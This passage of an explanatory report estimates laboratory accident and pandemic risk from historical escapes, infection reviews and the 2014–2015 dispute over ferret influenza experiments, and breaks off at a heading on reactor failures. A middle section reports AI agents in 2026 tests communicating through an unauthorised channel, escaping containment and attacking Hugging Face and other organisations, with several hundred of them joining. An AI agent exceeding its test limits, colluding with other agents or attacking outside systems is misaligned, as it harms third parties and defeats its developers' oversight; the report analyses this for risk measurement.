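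Infections among laboratory workers are much more common than escapes. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and counted 16 escapes separately. They attributed 69 per cent of the infections to procedural error, a broad category that covers poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture dish.

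That percentage depends heavily on one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the 309 infections. Of those, 109 came from a single American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories, staff in clinical ones, and children who lived with them. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 150 of the 154 to procedural error. Without the *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases, procedural error accounts for about 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41 per cent. It would still be a leading cause, but the review is weak evidence that seven in ten accidents with a dangerous virus would result from procedural error.

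In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than double the earlier total. Three extra years probably explain only a small part of the increase, so the total must depend heavily on where reviewers look. They also concluded that the causes of most infections are unknown or under-reported, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 69 per cent. Research laboratories reported 276 of the infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories reported 227 infections and five deaths.

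In the United States, anyone who holds a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, must immediately report any release to the Federal Select Agent Program. A release includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, so in most releases the agent never leaves the building. The programme received 273 reports in 2024. In 231 cases the release exposed workers, and 945 people received medical checks or treatment, but nobody fell ill.

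Only 83 of the reports came from the 230 organisations registered to work with select agents, or roughly one report for every three organisations. The other 190 came from unregistered organisations, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a sample sent for testing. Those 190 reports accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Nobody knows how many unregistered laboratories could have had such an accident, so their accident rate can't be calculated.

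Even the count of deaths depends on which cases are included. The select agent programme reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since the programme began in 2003. Blacksell and colleagues, however, list two fatal American infections with the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, which is a select agent. Both can be right, because the programme covers only regulated laboratories and exempts some weakened strains.

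### Influenza in 1977, anthrax in 1979, SARS in 2003 and 2004

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world, causing mostly mild illness in people under 21. H1N1 had vanished from the human population about twenty years earlier. Influenza viruses change constantly, yet this one closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950, as a virus kept frozen since then would.

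Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that a laboratory was responsible, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War. In 2006 researchers suggested that migratory birds at Siberian lakes had carried the virus, because they had found similar strains in the meltwater. Two years later another study showed that the meltwater strain had itself come from a laboratory. In their study of outbreaks, Dhawan and colleagues treat a laboratory release as established, and most specialists had come to accept some form of that view by 2010.

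Nobody has identified the laboratory, though, and the evidence fits more than one account. Many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a trait that vaccine developers select for, so the virus may have escaped during an experiment. Alternatively, a vaccine plant may have revived an old strain and failed to weaken it enough, after a 1976 outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base renewed interest in vaccines. An estimate of the risk of research accidents would include the first of these events but perhaps not the second.

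The anthrax outbreak of 1979 has a clearer cause. At a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a ceramics factory and the surrounding area. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the true figure may never be known.

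Officials blamed contaminated meat and gave false death reports to the victims' families. Senior officers at the plant knew what had happened, but nobody told the city authorities or the defence ministry in Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the accident thirteen years later. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself, but a contagious disease could have kept spreading while officials concealed its source.

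SARS passes between people, and it escaped from laboratories six times within a year of the 2003 epidemic. A student in Singapore caught it in August 2003 while working with West Nile virus, because SARS virus had contaminated the samples. In December, a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan caught it after hurriedly cleaning up a leak from a waste bag without proper protection, and then flew to a conference. The other four people infected worked or studied at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing.

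Two of the Beijing students fell ill in February 2004. According to official reports, one of them failed to inactivate a virus sample properly and contaminated a room where the other worked. Both went to hospital, but the institute does not seem to have disclosed their cases. A third student fell ill in March, although she did not work with SARS, and nobody has established how she caught it. She travelled home by train, and her mother caught the disease while caring for her and died. The student also infected a nurse, who infected five more people. Health officials recognised the outbreak only in April, and quarantined at least 747 people. They confirmed the February infections in May. If the institute had disclosed the first two cases in February, it might have closed the laboratory before the third student became infected.

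Of these six people, only the third Beijing student is known to have infected anyone else. Quick isolation helped in some cases, and it also helped that people with SARS rarely pass it on before they have symptoms. An influenza virus would be harder to stop because people can spread it before symptoms appear.

### What the lists leave out

Every list of lab accidents depends on somebody noticing an accident and reporting it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reviews the earlier lists and finds none complete, partly because they draw on case studies that rely on self-reporting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the select-agent rules, and federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

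Canadian data give a rough measure of how many laboratory infections public sources miss. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), by staff of the Public Health Agency of Canada, describes nine accidents that caused infections in those six years. Blacksell and colleagues had found only three Canadian infections in public sources for a period more than three times as long. Even if all three fell within the six years, public sources missed two-thirds of the cases. The numbers are small, and Canada may not be typical, but there is little reason to think that countries with weaker reporting do better.

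The locations of the reported infections also suggest underreporting. Nearly 79 per cent of the infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review occurred in North America. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, yet Blacksell and colleagues' review found African infections only in South Africa. It is much more likely that infections elsewhere went unnoticed or unpublished than that none occurred.

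Some accidents stay off the lists because people hide them. During the 1955 polio vaccine episode, a second manufacturer, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 cases of polio, and the report on them remained confidential. Animal diseases come to light more readily, partly because countries have stronger incentives to report them. Dhawan and colleagues point out that countries must report animal diseases within 24 hours of confirming them, and that a delay can bring trade bans and fines. The corresponding rules for human disease carry no tangible penalties. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from damaged drains at Pirbright, an English site shared by a research institute and a vaccine plant. Genetic analysis dated the escape to between 13 and 26 July, and Britain reported the outbreak on 3 August.

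An escape may also go unnoticed. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues simulated an outbreak that began with one infected worker at a laboratory in the Netherlands in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). In some runs, nobody detected the infections among the worker's colleagues and family, but the virus spread through chance contacts in the general population, and the outbreak would then be very hard to trace to the laboratory. For the more contagious viruses, this happened in up to 5 per cent of simulated escapes if each infection among close contacts had a 60 per cent chance of detection, and up to 15 per cent if the chance was 40 per cent. Influenza is especially hard to detect because people without symptoms can cause up to half of all infections.

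Laboratories can overlook their own mistakes. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a mild influenza strain with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the error. That same year, officials found vials of smallpox and other agents, some dating from 1946, in an unsecured government storeroom near Washington.

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of laboratories and the years they have operated, as well as a complete list of accidents. One survey found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, but no international registry exists to check it against. Counts are uncertain even for BSL-4 laboratories, the strictest level, in the United States, which keeps the most records. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office reported five, while the Federation of American Scientists listed twelve, including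 three under construction and two it could not confirm.

Lists of laboratory accidents can also include outbreaks that did not start in a laboratory. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used to make diagnostic materials, and tests had found live virus in those materials. A laboratory escape seemed the best explanation. But between 2000 and 2003 the virus reappeared far from any laboratory that worked with it, and it had hardly changed since 1995. It had persisted in nature for five years with little change, so perhaps it had done the same since 1963. The investigators reconsidered their conclusion, although nobody has found a natural mechanism that would keep the virus so stable.

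For the largest disasters, almost the only difficulty is establishing the origin. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but its source may remain in doubt for decades. Of the seven outbreaks that Dhawan and colleagues studied closely, only the 1977 influenza spread around the world, and the origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. Depending on how one classifies these two, accidents in laboratories or vaccine work have started zero, one or two pandemics. A count of zero supports only an upper bound on the rate, while a count of one supports a very rough estimate, which a second event would double.

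### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to find what a clean record can rule out. Suppose an accident has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without an accident is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

As *p* rises, a clean record becomes less likely. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

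*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Under the rule of three, if an accident has never happened in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability is about 3 divided by *n*. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no accidents would be less than about 5 per cent. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, since that chance also depends on what one believed about the rate beforehand.

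An incident from 2004 shows how weak the bound can be. A company working for the College of American Pathologists sent test samples containing live H2N2 influenza to 3,748 laboratories, nearly all of them in North America. H2N2 had not spread among people since 1968, so younger people would have had little immunity to it. Schrauder, Schweiger and colleagues (2006), in *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005*, examined staff at German laboratories that had received the samples and found no sign that any of the 14 people who had handled them had caught the virus. Dividing 3 by 14 gives an upper bound of 21 per cent on the risk of infection. The approximation is less accurate for small samples, and the exact bound is 19 per cent, so the study could not rule out a risk of almost one in five. The researchers presumed that other laboratories had also tested their staff, but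 knew of no published results, so there was very little usable data from an accident that involved thousands of laboratories.

None of the 945 people who received medical care after American releases in 2024 fell ill, which suggests a tighter upper bound on the risk of illness, about 0.3 per cent per person. However, many of them were exposed in the same incidents, so they are not 945 independent trials, and some took preventive drugs. The figure cannot be applied to workers who never notice their exposure.

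Bounding the risk of a catastrophe requires far longer records. One American record that analysts have used to calculate pandemic risk covers 2,044 laboratory-years. It included infections, but even if it had included none, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent a year, which is roughly one accident per laboratory every 700 years. Lowering the bound to one in a million a year would take about three million laboratory-years without an accident. If the survey's total of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories is right, all of them together would need about 850 years to accumulate that record.

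Missing reports weaken the bound further. If people record only a fraction *d* of accidents, the chance of a clean record rises to (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). In Canada, public sources included at most a third of infections. At that reporting rate, 2,044 laboratory-years with no recorded accidents would limit the true accident rate only to about 0.44 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the accident rate stays constant, so a record from laboratories doing routine work may not apply to those that make a virus more contagious.

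### Small accidents and large ones

Frequent small accidents can sometimes help predict rare large ones, so analysts need not always wait centuries for data. An epidemic can begin with a single infected worker, as happened with the SARS cases in Beijing. Estimates of how often workers become infected are therefore relevant to pandemic risk, provided that the infections involve similar microbes and similar work.

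Most recorded laboratory infections provide hardly any evidence about the chance of a pandemic. In Blacksell and colleagues' review of 309 infections, 81 per cent came from microbes in the second of four risk groups, which rarely cause serious disease and usually have a treatment. Only three came from the most dangerous group. A student who swallows *Salmonella* after handling a culture dish, for example, provides some evidence about hygiene in teaching laboratories.

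The largest accidents also tended to start with waste from sites that produced microbes in bulk, rather than with a dropped tube or a needle injury. In 2019 a plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the surrounding neighbourhoods. By the end of November 2020 the city had recorded 10,528 cases, about 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections in Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide review. The Sverdlovsk and Pirbright accidents likewise involved waste air or waste water, and an analyst who studied only injuries at the laboratory bench would have missed all three.

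The size of these events makes averages unreliable. An average number of cases per accident calculated in 2018 would have risen enormously after Lanzhou, and another very large accident could raise it again. Someone who studies only a period without such an accident will underestimate the average harm, even if they count carefully.

In *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks*, Dhawan (2025) used reports from 2000 to 2024 to try to predict which incidents would become serious. The models' scores ranked a fatal incident above a non-fatal one about 88 per cent of the time, and a large outbreak above a smaller one about 77 per cent of the time. That could help officials decide which incident to investigate first. But the models had low precision and wide confidence intervals, and they were built from reported incidents. They rank known accidents by severity, so they cannot be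 used to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic.

### AI agents outside their test environments

An AI agent is a model that can act through software, for instance by running programs or using websites. Developers test agents in closed environments before release, and some tests measure how well an agent can break into computer systems. As in research on a dangerous virus, the people running these tests have to create some of the danger they want to understand.

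In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of this kind and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents took part in the test. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

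The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own test had failed. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably been responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest test was in April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

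These disclosures describe failures without giving the number of comparable tests that went as planned. In a rare exception, the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate is roughly 4 to 15 per cent. This is not an estimate of how often agents escape, because unsanctioned actions are a much broader category than attacks on real companies. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on the failure rate.

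### How far the two records can be compared

The known AI incidents came to light within days or months, while officials took thirteen years to admit the Sverdlovsk accident. AI agents' messages and commands can leave a written record for investigators, whereas nobody has a comparable record of how the third Beijing student caught SARS. But such records help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic's case involved tests from several months earlier. The known cases also leave out any incident that neither the developer nor the victim noticed, so typical delays may be longer than these cases suggest.

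In both fields, disclosure depends largely on the organisation that had the accident. An infected worker may go to a hospital, and a hacked company may publish what it finds, but outsiders often cannot identify the source without help from the laboratory or the developer. The American select-agent programme reduces this dependence by requiring reports of small exposures as well as serious ones. A public list of only the conspicuous AI breaches would be little help in estimating how often agents overstep their limits in minor ways.

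AI developers can supply denominators more easily than biology laboratories can. They can count their test runs exactly, whereas nobody can now reconstruct how many laboratories kept old influenza strains in 1977. They can also repeat a test hundreds of times under the same conditions, which would be unethical with an escaping virus. Deciding what to count is harder. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case were in contact with one another, so the 700 that joined the attack were not 700 independent failures. Under the rule of three, they may be closer to one failure, much as the 109 *Salmonella* infections were a single outbreak.

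Once containment had failed, the AI agents in these incidents were easier to stop than a contagious virus would be. A virus reproduces in the people it infects, and the laboratory cannot recall it. The agents needed computers to run on, and their developers could shut them down once they knew what was happening. That protection would be weaker against an agent that could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control.

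An AI agent can look for weaknesses in its containment and try again when an attempt fails, whereas a microbe that gets out through a torn glove or a broken pipe has not searched for the gap. The agent's chance of escaping therefore depends on its abilities as well as on the quality of the barrier. Those abilities change with each new model, so a thousand runs without an escape may be a poor guide to how likely the next model is to escape.

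## Two calculations of the pandemic risk from influenza research

Analysts cannot estimate the probability of a laboratory pandemic from past accidents, because the record contains at most two cases, both disputed. They can instead divide the event into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply, which is the simplest form of probabilistic risk assessment. In 2014 and 2015, scientists on opposite sides of a dispute over influenza research applied this method to the same American accident reports. One side estimated the risk at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did the work, while the other estimated it at less than 1 in 33 billion.

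### The ferret experiments

By May 2015 the H5N1 strain of avian influenza had killed 440 of the 826 people known to have caught it, according to the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn?* (2015). The virus rarely passed between people. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had already made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which develop many of the same influenza symptoms as people. The researchers were looking for genetic markers that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. A US advisory board asked them to hold back publication because it feared the details would help someone build a weapon.

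In January 2012 the leading researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but they didn't end the pause until a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The debate then shifted from weapons to accidents. The research also seemed likely to grow. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) noted that 22 virologists had announced an interest in similar experiments on H7N9, another avian strain.

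### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

In December 2014, soon after the US government paused its funding for these experiments, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby published an illustrative calculation in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the following figures.

1. American laboratories licensed to hold select agents had reported four infections at BSL-3 over about 2,044 laboratory-years. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.2 per cent a year.
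2. Published models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that spread around the world.
3. The chance of a pandemic is therefore about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.
4. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion.
5. The virus might kill anywhere from 1 per cent of the people it infected, if it were much weaker than H5N1, to 60 per cent, which was close to the recorded rate for H5N1.

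The last two steps give the death toll:

*lowest: 0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 17 million*

*highest: 0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.6 billion*

However, the published article gave the lowest death toll as 2 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby corrected the figure in February 2015 in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research*. Their corrected estimate is that a year of this work in one laboratory has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of killing 20 million to 1.6 billion people, or 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths.

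The risk assessment was thus originally published in a scientific journal with a toll about ten times too small. An attentive reader could have caught the mistake, because the article correctly gave the lowest number of expected deaths as 2,000, but 0.01 per cent of 2 million is only 200. Even after the correction, a symposium summary that the US National Academies published in April 2015 repeated the wrong toll, as did a review of the controversy that July.

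Lipsitch and Inglesby said that their estimate might be too high, because most of this work takes place under stricter conditions than ordinary BSL-3 and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It might also be too low, because the four infections come from BSL-3 laboratories alone, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories. Nobody had published a separate figure for BSL-3.

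The estimate also depends on the choice of infection record. BSL-3 laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. That is about five times the yearly rate in the other record for the entire staff of an average laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby used both records, and from the institute's they calculated a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year.

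### Fouchier's estimate

Lipsitch presented these figures at the symposium in December 2014. Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense", as the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) records. Lipsitch invited anyone with better information to produce better numbers, and Fouchier produced his own a few weeks later.

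Fouchier objected mainly to using average accident rates for a laboratory with far stricter precautions than average. In an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, staff work at open-fronted cabinets. At Erasmus MC, according to Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, they handle the virus only inside airtight boxes, through fixed gloves. The air pressure in the boxes is low, so a leak would draw air inwards, and the air that leaves passes through two sets of filters. Only experienced staff may enter the laboratory, and they work in pairs when they handle animals. All are vaccinated against the strain, and anyone who may have been exposed gets antiviral drugs and goes into quarantine. Electronic monitors track the equipment, and American and Dutch inspectors check the site.

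This is a fair objection. An insurer would charge less for a concrete house with sprinklers than for an average one. Fouchier then tried to calculate how much lower the risk was at his own laboratory than at an average one.

1. None of the infections in the American reports involved a virus. People with access to the agents had accumulated about 70,000 person-years, so he put the rate for viruses below 1 in 70,000 per person per year.
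2. He assumed that the boxes, training and other precautions cut the risk at least tenfold.
3. Influenza vaccines prevent about 65 per cent of infections in healthy adults, which leaves 35 per cent of the risk.
4. Prompt treatment prevents about 80 per cent of the infections that remain.
5. The result is below 1 in 10 million per person per year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the chance of an infection is below one in a million per laboratory-year.

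This is about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2 per cent, and it covers only the infection of a worker. To estimate the chance that the worker would infect others, Fouchier started from the same 5 to 60 per cent and divided it by 100, because a vaccinated and treated person should give off much less virus. He divided by 100 again because quarantine would leave at most one person exposed, the worker's partner, instead of the roughly 100 people an adult normally meets in five days. He then halved the result because the virus was adapted to ferrets. Together with the low infection rate, these reductions gave an estimate of less than one case of further spread in 33 billion years.

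| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | What could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | Full accident reports and a count of BSL-3 laboratory-years |
| The infection spreads further | 5 to 60% | 0.00025 to 0.003% | Data on how soon laboratories detect and isolate infected staff |
| Both happen, per laboratory-year | 0.01 to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion | Follows from the first two rows |
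| Share of infected people who die | 1 to 60% | No figure, but considers this range unrealistic | No ethical experiment |

Fouchier also pointed out that nobody had recorded an infection in a decade of such experiments, and that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years. He therefore expected the next one to come from nature. He had good reason to want data from laboratories like his own, but there are so few of them that a decade without a recorded infection is weak evidence about such a rare event. If six laboratories had worked through all ten years, they would have accumulated 60 laboratory-years, and by the rule of three that record could not exclude an infection rate of 5 per cent a year per laboratory.

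### The disputed reductions

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, published alongside Fouchier's letter, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to almost every reduction. They said that no data supported the factor of ten, and that Fouchier had left bacterial infections out of his count but kept the years people spent working with bacteria. They also objected that he had treated zero infections in 70,000 person-years as a rate below 1 in 70,000, when the usual upper bound is three times that.

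They also accused him of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers on whom the 0.2 per cent figure is based were already vaccinated or were treated promptly after an accident, so the rate already reflects those measures.

Fouchier's calculation can be redone to take account of these criticisms. With the proper bound of 3 in 70,000, ten workers, and no further reductions, the infection rate is below about 0.04 per cent per laboratory-year, only about five times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate. Nearly all the rest of the 2,000-fold gap comes from the reductions Fouchier made for the precautions, the vaccine and the drugs. His precautions surely reduce the risk somewhat, and his critics agreed that an assessment should allow for them, but nobody had measured the size of the reduction.

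Lipsitch and Inglesby also raised an objection that adjusting these factors would not answer. All three recently publicised accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), including the contaminated influenza sample of 2014, began when staff removed material from a secure laboratory in the belief that it was safe. Airtight boxes in one laboratory do not protect people in another who receive a mislabelled tube, and those people may not have been vaccinated. Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. Even when somebody notices in time, they thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious, far short of Fouchier's factor of 100.

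The possibility of argument failure also matters greatly for a figure as low as 1 in 33 billion. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that Fouchier is right and a 1 per cent chance that his laboratory is no safer than the average in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation. The risk is then at least one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that he is wrong.

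The two sides also disagreed about whether results in ferrets apply to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among humans. His critics replied that he had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and that the experiments were meant to help predict human pandemics. If the results do not apply to people, the research is less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only a quarter of the viruses made in this way are dangerous to humans. The risk would be a quarter of what it would otherwise be, which they still considered exceptionally high, and health agencies that relied on the experiments would pursue the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier could answer that scientists learn basic biology from ferret studies even when the results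 are poor predictors, but much of the public case for the work was that it would help predict pandemics.

### Adding up risk over many laboratories

A laboratory's own risk may look acceptable even when the combined risk from all similar laboratories does not. Klotz, in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, published a simple formula for this in April 2015. Let *p* be the yearly chance that an infection escapes from one laboratory. The chance that it gets through the year without an escape is 1 − *p*. For *n* laboratories over *y* years, the chance of no escape at all is that number multiplied by itself *yn* times, so the chance of at least one escape is:

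*E = 1 − (1 − p)ʸⁿ*

Klotz assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, or 300 laboratory-years. He had counted 15 laboratories under the American funding pause and doubled that number. If *p*, the chance of an escape from one laboratory in one year, is 0.002, as in the American reports, the chance of at least one escape is 45 per cent. If *p* is one in a million, as Fouchier calculated, the chance is 0.03 per cent. With the American figure, the expected *number* of escapes is 300 times 0.002, or 0.6. The chance of at least one is lower than this because sometimes there would be two or more.

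Klotz argued that even 0.03 per cent was too high. He assumed that one escape in ten would cause a pandemic, and that the pandemic would infect 20 per cent of 7 billion people and kill 10 per cent of them, or 140 million:

*0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million = 4,200 expected deaths*

This amounts to 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz observed that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that was expected to cause that many deaths. At the higher infection rate, the same calculation gives about 6 million.

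Fouchier (2015) replied in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that "just over a handful" of laboratories did this work and that all of them had rigorous precautions. Klotz responded in comments to the government's advisory board that he had also counted work on SARS-like viruses. The number of laboratories matters less than this exchange suggests. Using six instead of 30 lowers the calculated deaths from 4,200 to 840.

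Variation between laboratories can matter more. If 29 of the 30 are as safe as Fouchier believes his to be, and one has the average rate from the American reports, the chance of an escape in ten years rises from 0.03 per cent to about 2 per cent, almost all of it from that one laboratory. A careful safety case for Erasmus MC is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the field as a whole. At the National Academies symposium, Rob Weyant of the CDC accepted that the existing laboratories were well run, but asked how anyone would oversee the work if their number grew ten or a hundred times.

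### The inputs that divide the two sides

Klotz's estimate of 4,200 deaths depends mostly on his assumption that one escape in ten would cause a pandemic. He used Fouchier's figure for infections but not Fouchier's figure for further spread. With Fouchier's range of 0.00025 to 0.003 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the same 30 laboratories would cause about one expected death in ten years, or fewer. Disagreement about airtight boxes and vaccines accounts for a factor of about 2,000, and disagreement about what happens after an infection accounts for a factor of about 20,000.

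Klotz cited several studies for the 10 per cent, though Fouchier complained that he gave no reason for it. But Klotz misread one of them, the simulation by Merler and colleagues. He took from it a 5 to 15 per cent chance of a pandemic, when that range is the chance that an outbreak spreads without anyone detecting it. Outbreaks that officials detect but fail to contain add to the chance of a pandemic, so the misreading probably made his figure too low.

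The chance of further spread also depends on how much patients vary in the number of people they infect. In his comments to the advisory board, which accompany the slides of the Foundation for Vaccine Research, Klotz cites calculations for a virus that each patient passes to two others on average. If all patients infect roughly the same number of people, a single case leads to uncontrolled spread about 80 per cent of the time. If a few patients infect many people and most infect nobody, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, because the first patient will probably infect no one.

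Researchers could measure some of these inputs. A complete count of BSL-3 laboratories and the hours people spend in them would improve the estimate of the infection rate. Comparisons between laboratories might show how much protection airtight boxes provide, and Fouchier agreed that his factor of ten needed further analysis. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, Buhnerkempe and colleagues examined how well ferret results match the spread of known strains in people. But nobody can ethically find out how easily a new virus would spread among humans, or how many people it would kill. Klotz (2019) put the chance that an escaped virus would seed a pandemic at 5 to 40 per cent, but admitted that "we really do not know" how virulent or transmissible it would be. He wrote that in the best case it would soon die out without killing anyone.

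### Gryphon's assessment

The US government hoped that an independent assessment would resolve the dispute. In July 2015, while Gryphon Scientific was working on the assessment, Rozell predicted in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that it would not. He argued that the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence and expressed their results in different units. An agreed assessment might at least give them a common language. Rozell also thought that expected deaths could mislead, because a 0.1 per cent chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9 per cent chance of one death have the same expected loss but call for different policies.

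Gryphon's analysts focused on relative risk because they lacked the data to estimate absolute risk. Their report nevertheless suggested a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a global pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They estimated that an outbreak of natural influenza from a laboratory could kill 4 million to 80 million people, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.

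These figures fall between the two earlier calculations. If 15 American laboratories did the work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply a yearly pandemic risk of 0.15 to 1.5 per cent, which is above Gryphon's whole range. If all 15 were as safe as Fouchier considered his own, even Gryphon's lowest figure would be more than 40,000 times too high. Gryphon's range therefore supports Fouchier's critics more than it supports him, but it is based on much of the same sparse data, and Gryphon's analysts did not consider absolute estimates reliable.

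*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends the range to the whole world. It doubles the risk to include misuse, then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. At the upper end, laboratories would cause about one pandemic for every four that arise naturally, and at the lower end about one for every 200. The calculation also assumes that foreign laboratories are on average as safe as American ones, which nobody has established.

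Some precautions make sense whether an infection happens once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million. Rozell recommended designing experiments to remove the hazard, for example by using a weakened strain. After a 2014 accident with anthrax, a CDC review found that a harmless strain would have worked just as well.

Better detection also reduces the pandemic risk at either infection rate. In the simulation by Merler and colleagues, up to 15 per cent of escapes spread unnoticed, compared with up to 5 per cent when health workers were more likely to detect infections among close contacts.

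The simulation starts with an infected worker, so it cannot show how often workers become infected. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate, those upper figures mean that an infection would spread unnoticed once in about 3,300 laboratory-years with the poorer detection and once in 10,000 with the better. At Fouchier's rate, both frequencies would be about 2,000 times lower, but better detection would still reduce the frequency by two-thirds. Whether that reduction is worth the cost of extra testing depends on how often workers become infected.

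## Calculated failure rates checked against later accidents

Nobody can check the influenza calculations against events because, as far as anyone knows, none of those experiments has started a pandemic. Nuclear engineers have multiplied small probabilities in much the same way since the 1960s, and several reactors have since melted down. Reactor calculations and NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle offer a rare chance to compare low stated probabilities with what later happened.

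### Two pumps and a shared cause

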